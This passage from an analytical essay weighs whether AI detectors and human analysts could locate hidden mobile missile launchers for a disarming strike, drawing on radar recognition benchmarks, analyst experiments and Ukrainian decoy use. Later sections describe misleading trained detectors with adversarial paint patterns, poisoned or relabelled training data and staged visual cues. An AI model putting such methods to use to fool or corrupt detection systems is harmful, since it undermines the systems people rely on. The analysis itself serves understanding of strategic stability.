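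Almost all of this evidence comes from aircraft. The ATRNet-STAR drone flew no higher than 400 metres and resolved details of 12 to 15 centimetres, about twice as fine as the best commercial radar satellites can. Liu and colleagues left the effect of coarser satellite images for later work. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) tested a change of resolution on its own. A standard detector trained on sharp images found 34 percent of the vehicles in coarser ones, with a precision of 55 percent. A method designed for the change found 71 percent, with a precision of 70 percent. If launchers were a thousand times rarer than the vehicles in that test, the second method's precision would fall to about 0.2 percent.

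### Large pretrained models and scarce data

Many researchers expect foundation models to help with unfamiliar conditions. A foundation model is a large network first trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, then adapted to a particular task with a few labelled ones. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which was trained on about 180,000 radar images, and found that it relied on the background even more than a network trained on photographs. SARATR-X scored 17 percent in the new scenes.

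Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, got much better results at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. He compared 16 pretrained networks on ten radar recognition tests, seven of them from ATRNet-STAR. The largest, which had 6.7 billion adjustable parameters and was trained on web photographs, averaged 34 percent with a simple classifier on top. A network about an eightieth of that size averaged 80 percent after further training on unlabelled radar images, and 84 percent after light fine-tuning. It also needed fewer labels. With 100 labelled images per vehicle type and the simple classifier, it was 50 percentage points more accurate than SARATR-X.

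This network scored 48 percent in the new scenes, well above the best score Liu and colleagues had reported, 34 percent. But its unlabelled training images were a random 70 percent of ATRNet-STAR, and Shaya notes that the familiar-scene and new-scene tests split the same images in different ways. The network had therefore been trained on most of the new-scene test images, though without their labels. A version that had not been trained on them scored 27 percent.

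A real attacker could get some of this help, because it can photograph another country's forests and roads for years without labelling the images. But Inkawhich's images showed the target vehicles already parked in the new scenes. Launchers spend most of peacetime in garages, so few images would show them in their wartime hiding places.

Simulated images may fill some of the gap. In one of Inkawhich's tests, networks trained only on computer-generated radar images of the MSTAR vehicles and then had to name the real ones. A network that had learned only from photographs, with no further radar training, scored 21 percent. The best result was 89 percent, from a fully fine-tuned SARATR-X. That is strong for synthetic training data, but every test image showed one of ten known vehicles, so the test did not measure whether training on simulated launchers makes a detector flag more ordinary trucks.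 Labelled images are still scarce, which Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built a newer radar foundation model, describe in *SAMBA* as a severe limit on practical use.

These recognition tests contain no empty ground, and most of the vehicle types appear about equally often. Treating one type as the launcher gives an estimate of how a network would perform in a search. A network that is wrong 3.6 percent of the time in a 40-type test would, on average, mistake about 0.09 percent of other vehicles for launchers (3.6 percent divided by 39). Among 100 launchers and a million other vehicles, it would flag 96 launchers and about 920 others, so its precision would be 9 percent. The table applies the same method to several tests.

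| Test | One type's share of the test | Vehicles correctly named | Precision with 100 launchers among a million vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR (Shaya) | about 1 in 10 | 99.1% | 9% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes (Liu and colleagues) | about 1 in 40 | 96.4% | 9% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes (Inkawhich) | about 1 in 40 | 99.4% | 39% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes (Shaya) | about 1 in 40 | 22.8% | 0.1% |
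| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes (Inkawhich) | about 1 in 40 | 47.6% | 0.4% |

These figures are rough. A purpose-built launcher detector could do better, because a 20-metre missile truck is easier to tell from a family car than one family car is from another. But the calculation leaves out false alarms from sheds, rocks and trees. Either way, the drop in performance from familiar to new scenes is large enough to matter.

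### General-purpose models on satellite photographs

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, need no special training for a task like this. Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RRS-10K*, tested 43 of them on 10,738 satellite photographs of military places in 24 countries. Most questions offered four possible answers. The best model overall, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 71 percent. It scored 82 percent when asked whether a picture showed a launch site, training ground, radar facility, port, barracks or airport.

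The models did worse at drawing a box around an object from a description. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50 percent and Gemini 3 Flash scored zero. Gemini was right 86 percent of the time about whether a particular object was present. If it were wrong equally often whether or not the object was there, it would raise about 1.4 million false flags over the 10 million patches of the launcher example, or some 16,000 for every launcher it found.

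Companies have released stronger models since these tests, but fine detail remains a weakness. In *RICapBench* (2026), a test from November, 15 general and specialised models had trouble describing individual objects in satellite and aerial images and how those objects were arranged. For now, such models look more useful for checking what a dedicated detector has flagged than for searching raw images.

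### The 2019 dispute over near-perfect detection

These results help to settle parts of an argument that ran in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, in autumn 2019. Loss and Johnson based their case on both the shortage of launcher photographs and the problem of unfamiliar conditions. An algorithm that learns every pattern in its training images also learns accidental ones and can fail badly on new images. If it learns only the strongest patterns, it is less likely to fail badly but makes more mistakes on individual images.

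They added that a photograph shows a vehicle's shape but not its purpose, and that sharper or three-dimensional images would require exponentially more computing. The owner of the launchers would also change their design. A disarming strike happens only once, so the attacker can never check the detector against experience from earlier strikes. Loss made the same point in his longer paper, writing that a perfect record in simulated launcher hunts would not guarantee success in a war.

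Three weeks later Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that no military would use such a detector alone. He accepted that AI has technical limits but thought the rest of the military system could make up for many of them:

- Spies, drones and satellites collect training images that the public never sees.
- Knowledge of an enemy's habits and last known positions narrows the search.
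- People can check the flags against other evidence.
- Groups of drones can carry different sensors, which reduces false alarms.

He also questioned the standard that Loss and Johnson had set, arguing that an attacker needs to know where the launchers are only at one moment when it can strike, not every day.

Several of Loss and Johnson's claims about AI are now outdated. They wrote that it could not learn rich concepts from a few examples or easily transfer knowledge from one area to another. Pretrained models now do both to a useful degree, as Inkawhich's results with few labels and with simulated images show. They also doubted that AI could infer an object's purpose from its appearance. In Lai and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash identified the purpose of a military facility 67 percent of the time, which is far from reliable but well above chance.

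Loss and Johnson's argument about computing was weak even in 2019. They illustrated it with the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, where the number of possible routes rises very steeply as the list grows. By contrast, the work of searching images grows roughly in proportion to the area. The Missouri team covered its whole search area with 19.7 million windows. Loss and Johnson also cited the theorem that no algorithm is best at every possible problem. An attacker has only one problem to solve, so the theorem is little help in judging how well a detector could solve it.

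Besides lowering the detection threshold, developers can correct for class imbalance during training. The xView dataset of satellite images has 210,938 small cars but only 55 helicopters. Pritt limited the number of examples he used from each class and gave rare classes more weight in training. Examples of just 83 graders, a type of earthmoving vehicle, were enough to improve his excavator detector.

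Kallenborn also suggested that quantum computers would help by speeding up AI, which has not happened so far. The gains since then have come from larger networks and datasets running on conventional chips, although he did expect specialised AI chips to help.

Loss and Johnson's warning about unfamiliar conditions has held up best. The strongest neural network for radar images in these tests correctly classified 99 percent of vehicles in familiar scenes but fewer than half in new ones, even though it had been given unlabelled images of the new scenes. Their point about the one-off strike still holds.

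Kallenborn's window of opportunity does not remove either difficulty. An attacker that waits for the right moment needs to know the launchers' locations for less time, but it still has to know where nearly all of them are at that moment, and that the moment has come. Kallenborn acknowledges that in a crisis neither side could be sure whether the window was open. He considers that uncertainty dangerous in itself, because each side might misread the other's precautions as preparations to attack.

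An attacker could try to measure a detector's recall beforehand by checking how often it finds launchers already located through a spy or by watching a garrison gate. But those launchers would tend to be the easiest to find, so the estimate would probably be too high.

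## Experiments with analysts who check the flags

Kallenborn expected people to catch a detector's mistakes by checking its flags against other evidence. The US Air Force tested something close to this in the 1990s, and psychologists have since studied how people search for rare things. People can check flags quickly, but they miss more targets when targets are rare, and bad cues from a machine may make them perform worse.

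### A simulated launcher and a lookalike truck

In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), ten operators, most of them military aircrew, each judged 1,560 simulated radar images. The target was the launcher for the Scud-B, a Soviet short-range missile, and the confuser was the M-548, an American tracked cargo carrier.

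Each operator saw the same set of 312 images five times. Each image showed a square of ground with 15, 45 or 135 trees, at a resolution of 0.6 or 1.2 metres. Most contained a launcher, which faced one of five directions, and up to three M-548s. Operators pressed one of six keys to show how sure they were that a launcher was or wasn't there. If they thought there was one, they clicked on it, and a click on the wrong object counted as both a miss and a false alarm.

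On average they found 93 percent of the launchers, with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. Resolution made no significant difference to either figure, though operators were slower and less confident with the coarser images. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, operators detected fewer launchers in much coarser images, finding 87 percent at 2.6 metres compared with 94 percent at about 1.2 by 1.8 metres.

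Denser trees had a small effect. False alarms rose from about 3 percent to 4 percent in the densest scenes, and operators took 4.9 seconds to reject a scene correctly, compared with 3.5 seconds in the sparsest. The direction the launcher faced had a larger effect. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, operators would find about 99 percent of launchers seen from the side but 95 percent of those seen head-on. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 3, was 2.8 for side views and 1.8 for head-on views.

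The M-548s, the focus of the experiment, had no effect on accuracy, but two or more of them slowed the operators by about 0.3 seconds. See and colleagues concluded that the truck was not very confusing. It is 6 metres long, compared with 13 metres for the launcher, and the machine gun on its cab left a distinctive tail in the radar image. They had picked it because engineers commonly use it as a launcher lookalike when testing recognition software. They suggested repeating the experiment with the M-520, a wheeled truck almost 10 metres long.

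The experiment shows that trained people can tell a launcher from a much smaller vehicle in a clean radar image. The test was easy in other ways too. No launcher stood under trees or in their shadow. Operators saw every image five times, and their hit rate rose from 90 percent in the first round to 99 percent in the last. By my count, 77 percent of the images in the set contained a launcher.

Operators never raised a false alarm on a scene without vehicles, but there were only 12 such scenes, viewed 600 times in all. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in 200.

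The earlier search of 10 million patches flagged 95 real launchers and raised 10,000 false alarms. If analysts with a 93 percent hit rate and a 4 percent false-alarm rate checked those flags, they would confirm 88 of the launchers and 400 of the false alarms, raising precision from 1 percent to 18 percent. Even 18 percent is probably optimistic, because the false alarms are objects that already fooled the detector.

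### When the cues are wrong

A companion study, *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), used real radar images taken by a fighter over a Florida air base. Every image contained a Scud launcher, a communications van and a German MAN truck. The truck was a better confuser than the M-548 because it was 9 metres long and had a similar layout to the launcher. Twelve observers had to find the launcher in 180 images, once without help and once with four boxes drawn by software around suspicious spots.

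Without help, the analysts were right 79 percent of the time, ranging from 95 percent on open ground to 63 percent among scattered pines. With the boxes they were also right 79 percent of the time, but they felt surer of their answers. Their accuracy with the boxes varied widely depending on where the boxes fell.

| Where the four boxes fell | Correct, all sites | Correct, among pines | Seconds per correct answer, all sites | Confidence among pines (1 to 6) |
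|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 79% | 63% | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| No box on any vehicle | 71% | 51% | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Launcher and MAN truck boxed | 80% | 53% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| All three vehicles boxed | 88% | 82% | 4.2 | 4.6 |

When every box was wrong, observers did worse than with no help, and they took 14.5 seconds to find the launcher among the pines. It is also worrying that when boxes marked both the launcher and the truck (third row), observers searching among the pines were right less often than without boxes, yet much more confident.

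The rows aren't directly comparable, though, because the first covers all 180 images and each of the others covers a different set of 60. Images that the software got wrong may also have been harder for people, and the paper doesn't include unaided scores for each set. On open ground, observers with all-false boxes were right every time, which suggests that the sets did differ. The harm from false cues is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

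See and colleagues also review older experiments on how many false cues operators can tolerate. In a 1986 radar simulation, operators picked the right target 67 percent of the time without cues and did no better when the software added three false cues per image. With one false cue they reached 90 percent. In a launcher search, the detector raises only one false flag per ten square kilometres. That rate seems tolerable by this standard, but it means an analyst would usually be looking at a scene whose only cue is false.

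### Missing what is rare

Most of these experiments showed a target in every or nearly every image. In the queue of 10,095 flags, fewer than one in a hundred is a launcher, and people miss more targets when targets are that rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts the original laboratory result, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of trials contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

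The Air Force operators also missed 7 percent. If the rarity of launchers raised their miss rate to 30 percent, they would overlook about 28 of the 95 launchers the detector flagged. Together with the five the detector missed, about a third of the force would escape.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that making targets rare doesn't reliably change how well people can tell them from other things. It does make people readier to answer "not there", which cuts false alarms, just as a stricter threshold does for a detector. If the Air Force operators moved their threshold far enough to miss 30 percent of the real launchers, and their scores followed bell curves, they would confirm only about 35 of the 10,000 false flags. Two-thirds of the flags they confirmed would be real launchers.

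Experience doesn't seem to help. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect stubborn.

The laboratory figures may still overstate the problem. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and an analyst looking for launchers would seldom find out. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), by Caruso and colleagues, reports that both experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells became more cautious about rare cells only when they got feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

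On the other hand, analysts would know that launchers are rare even without feedback after each image. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of trials. Launchers are rarer than that in the flag queue, and the shift grows as targets get rarer.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention instead. Two analysts are unlikely to daydream at the same moment, so a second reader would recover many launchers missed this way, but fewer if the misses came from caution that both analysts shared.

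Supervisors could also slip images known to show launchers into the analysts' queue. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people were more willing to report rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

### Giving in to the machine

Analysts tend to dismiss flags when real targets are rare and to accept them when they trust the detector. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the second tendency in 236 West Point cadets. In May 2025 the cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

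The cadets gave in to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials and the public in 9 percent. Those percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model gives about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. At the cadets' rate, analysts who had correctly dismissed all 10,000 false flags would change their minds and accept about 800 of them after seeing the detector's advice.

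Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The trial counts cast doubt on that conclusion. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, which makes about 519 trials, close to the 516 reported. The 45 percent therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

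Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests resemble the real task. But radar networks do far worse in new scenes than in familiar ones, so analysts who had heard only how well the detector did in familiar scenes would trust it too much.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. An analyst who can confirm a flag with one key, but must write a justification to dismiss it, would face the same temptation to accept wrong flags.

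None of this applies to launchers that the detector never flags. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such misses, because their participants always made their own judgement before seeing any advice. In a real search nobody would look at the unflagged patches, so checking the flags more carefully would not recover the launchers in them.

### Ten thousand flags against the clock

The Air Force operators took 4.1 seconds on average to reject a scene correctly and 3.2 seconds to find a launcher. At 4.1 seconds per flag, one person would need about 11.5 hours to get through the 10,095 flags. Other experiments suggest faster and slower paces.

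| Time per flag | Source of the pace | Total work | Analysts needed to finish in 5 minutes | Analysts needed to finish in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | Review of candidate missile sites in China, 2017 | 3.4 hours | about 40 | 4 |
| 4.1 seconds | See and colleagues, simulated scenes | 11.5 hours | about 140 | 12 |
| 14.5 seconds | See and colleagues, all-false cues among pines | 41 hours | about 490 | 41 |
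| 60 seconds | A careful look at each flag | 168 hours | about 2,000 | 168 |

The five-minute column matters because a Scud launcher can drive away three to five minutes after firing, but by then the launch flash has shown the searcher where to look. Even ten minutes after a launcher leaves a known point, the detector would raise only about 14 false flags in the circle the launcher could have reached, and one analyst could check those in a minute.

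An attacker planning a disarming strike has to find launchers before they fire, while they sit at hide sites, perhaps for hours. Checking a new set of images every hour would take 12 analysts on duty at the 4.1-second pace, or roughly 50 people working in shifts. A large state can afford that, and the analysts' errors are a bigger obstacle than the labour. The hour starts when the satellite takes the picture, though, so any delay in delivering it leaves the analysts less time.

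Software has already reduced the labour needed for other kinds of targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Those targets were conventional, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about finding hidden launchers.

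Better cues help accuracy more than speed. In the 1997 study, observers were most accurate when the boxes fell on vehicles and not on trees, but they weren't significantly faster than they were without boxes.

Ranking the flags by score saves much more time. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for moving the threshold, the top 168 flags would contain 68 launchers, and one analyst could check them in about 11 minutes. The next 917 would take another hour and contain 17 more launchers. The last 9,010 would take over ten hours and contain only 10 launchers. An attacker who wants damage limitation could stop after the first hour or so. For a disarming strike, the last ten launchers matter as much as the first, but only one in 900 of those last flags is real, and tired analysts are most likely to miss launchers there.

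AI agents could do part of that work as second readers. If a general-purpose model judged both launchers and false flags correctly 86 percent of the time, as Gemini 3 Flash did with objects in Lai and colleagues' test, it would cut the 10,000 false flags to 1,400, and people could check the remaining flags in under two hours. But it would also discard 13 of the 95 launchers. If the model only reordered the queue, no launchers would be discarded, but people would still have to check every flag to be sure of finding them all.

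A second reader adds little if it defers to the first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies whether language models that look for security holes in software rely too heavily on reassurance from an automatic scanner. One remedy it tests comes from research on people, who rely less on a machine's answer if they have to commit to their own first. Launcher analysts and AI second readers could likewise judge each image before they see the detector's box or score.

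## Decoys, disguised launchers and attacks on the detector

The false alarms described so far come from sheds, tankers and other objects that resemble launchers by chance. A defender can cause more by setting out decoys, and can make real launchers harder to detect by disguising them as civilian trucks or keeping them in tunnels or under cover. It can also mislead the trained model with painted patterns or false data.

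### A ceiling on precision

Suppose there are L launchers and D decoys, and the detector flags a share r of the launchers and a share d of the decoys. Even if it never flagged anything else, its precision would be:

precision = (r × L) / (r × L + d × D)

When the detector flags decoys as often as launchers (d = r), precision is L / (L + D). With 100 launchers and 300 such decoys, it is 25 percent however good the detector is. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it drops launchers and decoys at the same rate. Even 300 cruder decoys, flagged half as often as launchers, would still limit precision to 40 percent.

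Decoys barely affect the precision of a detector that already raises many false alarms. The detector in the launcher example raised 10,000, so 285 flagged decoys would lower its precision only from 0.94 to 0.92 percent. Decoys start to matter once the searcher has eliminated nearly all ordinary false alarms. The table therefore starts from a much better detector, with the same 95 percent recall but only one false alarm per million patches. The defender's numbers are illustrative.

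| Defender's measure | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 10 | 90% |
| 300 decoys that look just like launchers | 95 | 5 | 295 | 24% |
| Launchers look just like 10,000 civilian trucks, and the detector flags that kind of truck | 95 | 5 | 9,510 | 1% |
| Launchers look just like 10,000 civilian trucks, and the detector ignores that kind of truck | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0% |
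| Half the launchers are in tunnels, or a painted pattern halves recall | 48 | 52 | 10 | 83% |

An attacker with enough weapons could strike all 390 flagged places and hit as many launchers as it would without decoys, but it would need nearly four times the weapons. Decoys protect the launchers only if the attacker runs short of weapons or time, or if the uncertainty keeps its leaders from attacking at all. Tunnels and disguise can keep launchers off the target list altogether, which is a bigger problem for an attacker attempting a disarming strike.

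### Wooden and inflatable launchers in Ukraine

The best-documented recent decoys are in Ukraine. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher mounted on a truck. Russian drones spotted the replicas and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. That count comes from one anonymous Ukrainian official. The example also involves people watching drone video, who are easier to fool with painted wood than searchers who also have radar.

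The replicas may have inflated Russia's count of the launchers it had destroyed. An American diplomat remarked that Russia had claimed more hits on HIMARS than the 16 the United States had sent by then, and the Pentagon said it could account for all 16 launchers. Russia also exaggerates its successes, so nobody knows how many of the claims came from decoys. The same error could be fatal in a disarming strike, because an attacker that knew of 100 launchers and stopped after 100 apparent kills might have destroyed 25 launchers and 75 decoys, leaving 75 launchers intact.

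Russia uses decoys too, some of them Chinese inflatables. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Telegraph, describes online listings for inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers. Some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. One manufacturer, Gauss, claims that its models imitate the heat and radio emissions of real equipment, and that its inflatable hangars have their own heat signature. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) also reports that the decoys can deceive radar, but without measurements it is hard to know which radars, or from what distance.

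Brüggmann puts Russia's imports of such replicas at about 110 million euros. Militarnyi points out that the customs code behind this figure also covers sports and camping goods, so Russia probably spent less than that on decoys.

A decoy's placement can matter as much as its appearance. In December 2026 Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had left in plain view near much better hidden real ones. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish deception that makes the enemy unsure from deception that makes him sure of the wrong thing. The dummies in plain view are meant to make him sure of the wrong thing. The owner of nuclear launchers only needs to create doubt, since a leader who is unsure of the target list may decide not to strike.

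Decoys have not stopped Ukraine from hitting Russian launchers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes* that Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed hits on several Iskander and S-400 systems in recent months. The Ukrainian military counts 13 launchers destroyed or damaged since August (h.ua, *Дві операції України проти російської балістики та «шахедів»*, 2026). Ukrainian and Western intelligence helps find the areas where launchers gather and wait. When a launcher fires, drones can fly to the launch point and search for it.

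That method largely defeats decoys, because a wooden launcher cannot fire a missile. It suits a campaign that wears a force down over months, but not a disarming strike, which has to come before any launch. Still, the Ukrainian evidence suggests that large vehicles are getting harder to hide. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Militarnyi, attributes the growing use of decoys to constant drone surveillance, which has made concealment difficult.

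### How a searcher tells a decoy from a launcher

With 300 decoys to 100 launchers, the odds that a flagged object is real are 1 to 3. To reach 90 percent precision the searcher needs odds of 9 to 1, and so further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27. That is tiny beside the ratio of about 900,000 that it takes to pick launchers out of 10 million patches of ground. The difficulty is that decoy builders have chosen the remaining objects to be alike. Several kinds of evidence might still separate them:

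- **Radar return.** Plain plastic sheet reflects little radar. A builder can add metal, but a launcher's pattern of bright points changes with the viewing angle, and copying it from every angle is much harder than copying its outline.
- **Heat.** A truck that has just driven has a hot engine and warm tyres. A heater can imitate them for as long as its power lasts. But a launcher that has been parked overnight is cold too, so a cold object need not be a decoy.
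- **Movement.** An inflatable stays where its crew put it, and satellites that return for several days can pick out the objects that never move. On moving-target radar, though, a launcher is only a dot, and any heavy truck at the right speed will do as a decoy.
- **Crew behaviour.** Real launchers travel with guards and support vehicles, and they leave tracks. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that Russian forces have put dummy soldiers at false air-defence positions along roads. Mannequins don't walk about or change shifts.
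- **Communications.** A unit that reports to headquarters sends radio signals, which a satellite may locate. The defender can transmit false ones, or order the real crews to keep silent.

Suppose launchers pass each of these five tests 90 percent of the time and decoys pass 45 percent of the time. Passing one test then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and passing all five has a ratio of 32 if the errors are independent. Among the 95 launchers and 285 decoys that the detector flagged, about 56 launchers and 5 decoys would pass every test. Precision would be 91 percent, but the searcher would discard 39 launchers. Adding up the evidence and keeping doubtful cases instead would retain some of those launchers but let more decoys through.

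The defender can respond at little expense by making its launchers behave like decoys. If the real crews park for days, stay off the radio and keep their guards out of sight, the tests based on heat, movement, crews and communications become much less useful. Crews can do this only for a while, because they need orders, food and, eventually, a launch site.

Better decoys also cost more. A plastic shape costs a few hundred dollars, while a decoy that drives needs a vehicle, a driver, fuel and perhaps an escort. Kallenborn thought that advances in robotics would help with decoys, such as underwater drones that imitate nuclear submarines. A driverless truck could similarly imitate a launcher on land, which would save the driver's wages but not the cost of the truck.

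An attacker could also train its detector on photographs of known decoys, as Pritt did with graders. A defender therefore has reason to keep its best decoys in storage until a crisis, but then it can't be sure they work.

### Launchers on commercial trucks

Iran hid its missile launchers among civilian trucks and also built many of them from civilian trucks. Atashjameh (2025, *Ballistic Missile Launchers*) attributes this mainly to money and sanctions, since commercial chassis and trailers are cheap and easy to buy and modify. The design also helped conceal the launchers in ordinary traffic. Different factories make the parts, so losing one site does not halt production, and workshops can replace damaged parts quickly. Atashjameh concludes that destroying many launchers would weaken Iran's missile force only temporarily.

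He does not say how much harder such launchers are to find, and Israel said it had put about two-thirds of Iran's launchers out of action in June 2025. The chassis hides little if the missile on it is exposed, so the crew also has to cover the missile. The covered vehicle then has to look like something common on local roads.

A completely disguised launcher would be very hard to identify by appearance alone. If 100 launchers looked exactly like 10,000 civilian trucks, the searcher would need other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 900 to reach 90 percent precision, compared with 27 for the decoys. That evidence would have to come from behaviour, such as a freight truck spending a week in a wood or setting out from a missile base. Keeping custody of each launcher from the garrison gate would also work, because the searcher would already know which truck was the launcher.

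Weapons can travel unnoticed in civilian trucks. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, cites Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft with small drones hidden in tractor-trailers. But an intercontinental missile weighs tens of tonnes and normally needs a special carrier with many axles, so the method suits shorter-range missiles best. Most of North Korea's launchers are for shorter-range missiles, so it could copy Iran more easily than Russia could with its intercontinental Yars.

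### Tunnels and cover

Cameras and radar cannot see a launcher inside a tunnel, so a better detector will not find it. The searcher has to watch the entrances, which do not move. A launcher must come out to fire unless its owner has built a launch position inside. If 100 launchers share 400 entrances, the attacker can try to block all 400, and the empty tunnels then have the same effect as decoys.

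Cover above ground is weaker but quicker to set up. In the 1997 radar experiment, unaided observers did much worse among scattered pines than on open ground. The inflatable hangars in Gauss's catalogue would add false hide sites. pimpale, who expects satellites and AI to locate most dispersed launchers, concedes that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. If so, the attacker's advantage would depend on striking before the defender finished building them.

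### Misleading the trained model

A detector learns which arrangements of pixels go with a launcher. Someone with a copy of it can calculate which changes to an image would lower the detector's score most, then print that pattern on a sheet or paint it on a vehicle. The pattern may look meaningless to a person but cause the detector to miss the vehicle. The same method can make an empty patch of ground score high.

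Such patterns are difficult to use against satellites. At half-metre resolution a launcher covers about 240 pixels, so details much smaller than half a metre blur away. The pattern also has to work despite changes in light, dirt and viewing angle. Paint that fools a camera does not affect a radar image, which depends on the shape and material of the surface. The biggest difficulty is that the defender will not normally have a copy of the attacker's detector. It can train its own and hope that the two make similar mistakes, or it can hide the launcher under a net instead.

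*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops practise changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them, and feeding that AI junk or poisoned data. This is evidence of effort, but armies have good reason to keep quiet about whether it succeeds. Without public trials on launchers photographed from orbit, outsiders can't measure how much these methods reduce a detector's recall.

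The tests of radar networks give an indirect reason to take the threat seriously. The networks' accuracy collapsed in unfamiliar scenes, even though nobody was trying to deceive them. A defender may only need to hide launchers in a kind of place where the attacker has never photographed one.

False data can also mislead a detector while the attacker is still training it. Kallenborn suggested changing the labels on an enemy's training images, which would require access to its computers, or releasing manipulated images for it to collect. The owner of the launchers can also stage what satellites see, for example by parading them for years with a bright panel on the cab. A network might come to rely on the panel, much as the MSTAR networks relied on the ground around the vehicles, and miss more launchers when the crews remove it in a crisis. An attacker can guard against this by blanking out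 parts of its images to see what the network depends on, as Shaya did, and by comparing detectors trained on different sources.

### Whether AI helps the hider more

Edward Geist, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, argues that AI will help those who hide at least as much as those who search. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) presents an early version of this argument, and Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) develops it. Others disagree. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, quotes the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, who fears that sensors everywhere and analysis of their data will together make mobile missiles reliably detectable.

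As Lin explains it, Geist's case against the searcher has two parts. The first concerns unreliable data. A searcher whose reports may be faulty or planted has to decide which to discount. More reports cannot settle that, because they may be unreliable too, so the searcher has to bring in assumptions from outside the data. If those assumptions are wrong, extra data may only make the searcher more confident in the wrong answer.

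Many different arrangements of forces could explain the same set of sensor reports, and finding the one that fits best can take longer as reports accumulate. If a satellite photographs 10 trucks twice, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the trucks in the first picture with those in the second. Good methods find the best pairing quickly for two pictures, but for three or more, no known method is quick in every case. A plan for a disarming strike depends on the calculation finishing before the launchers move.

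Lin points out that this difficulty applies to the worst cases, which may be rare in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. But approximations rest on assumptions about the problem, which a clever defender would try to violate. The argument about computation applies mostly to custody, which requires following many similar trucks over time. It applies less to searching a single set of images, because that work grows roughly in proportion to the area.

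Geist's point about what each side knows is stronger. The owner of the launchers can photograph them with its own satellites and drones, train detectors on the images and test countermeasures until the detectors fail. The attacker has only the images it has collected, some of which may be false. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that generative adversarial networks could produce false sensor signatures of missile units. In these networks, one program makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and both improve by competing. They also imagine "fog of war machines" that would plan such deceptions automatically. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, lists faked images, false signals and radar deception among the methods.

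The defender is also at a disadvantage, because it knows its launchers but not the attacker's sensors, software or spies, and so can design a deception to fool the wrong detector. Geist and Blumenthal themselves warn that a deception is worse than useless once the enemy sees through it. A defender that trusted its decoys and left its launchers in the open would then have exposed the launchers as well as wasted money on the decoys. Even a successful deception does not protect a launcher from the weapons that do arrive.

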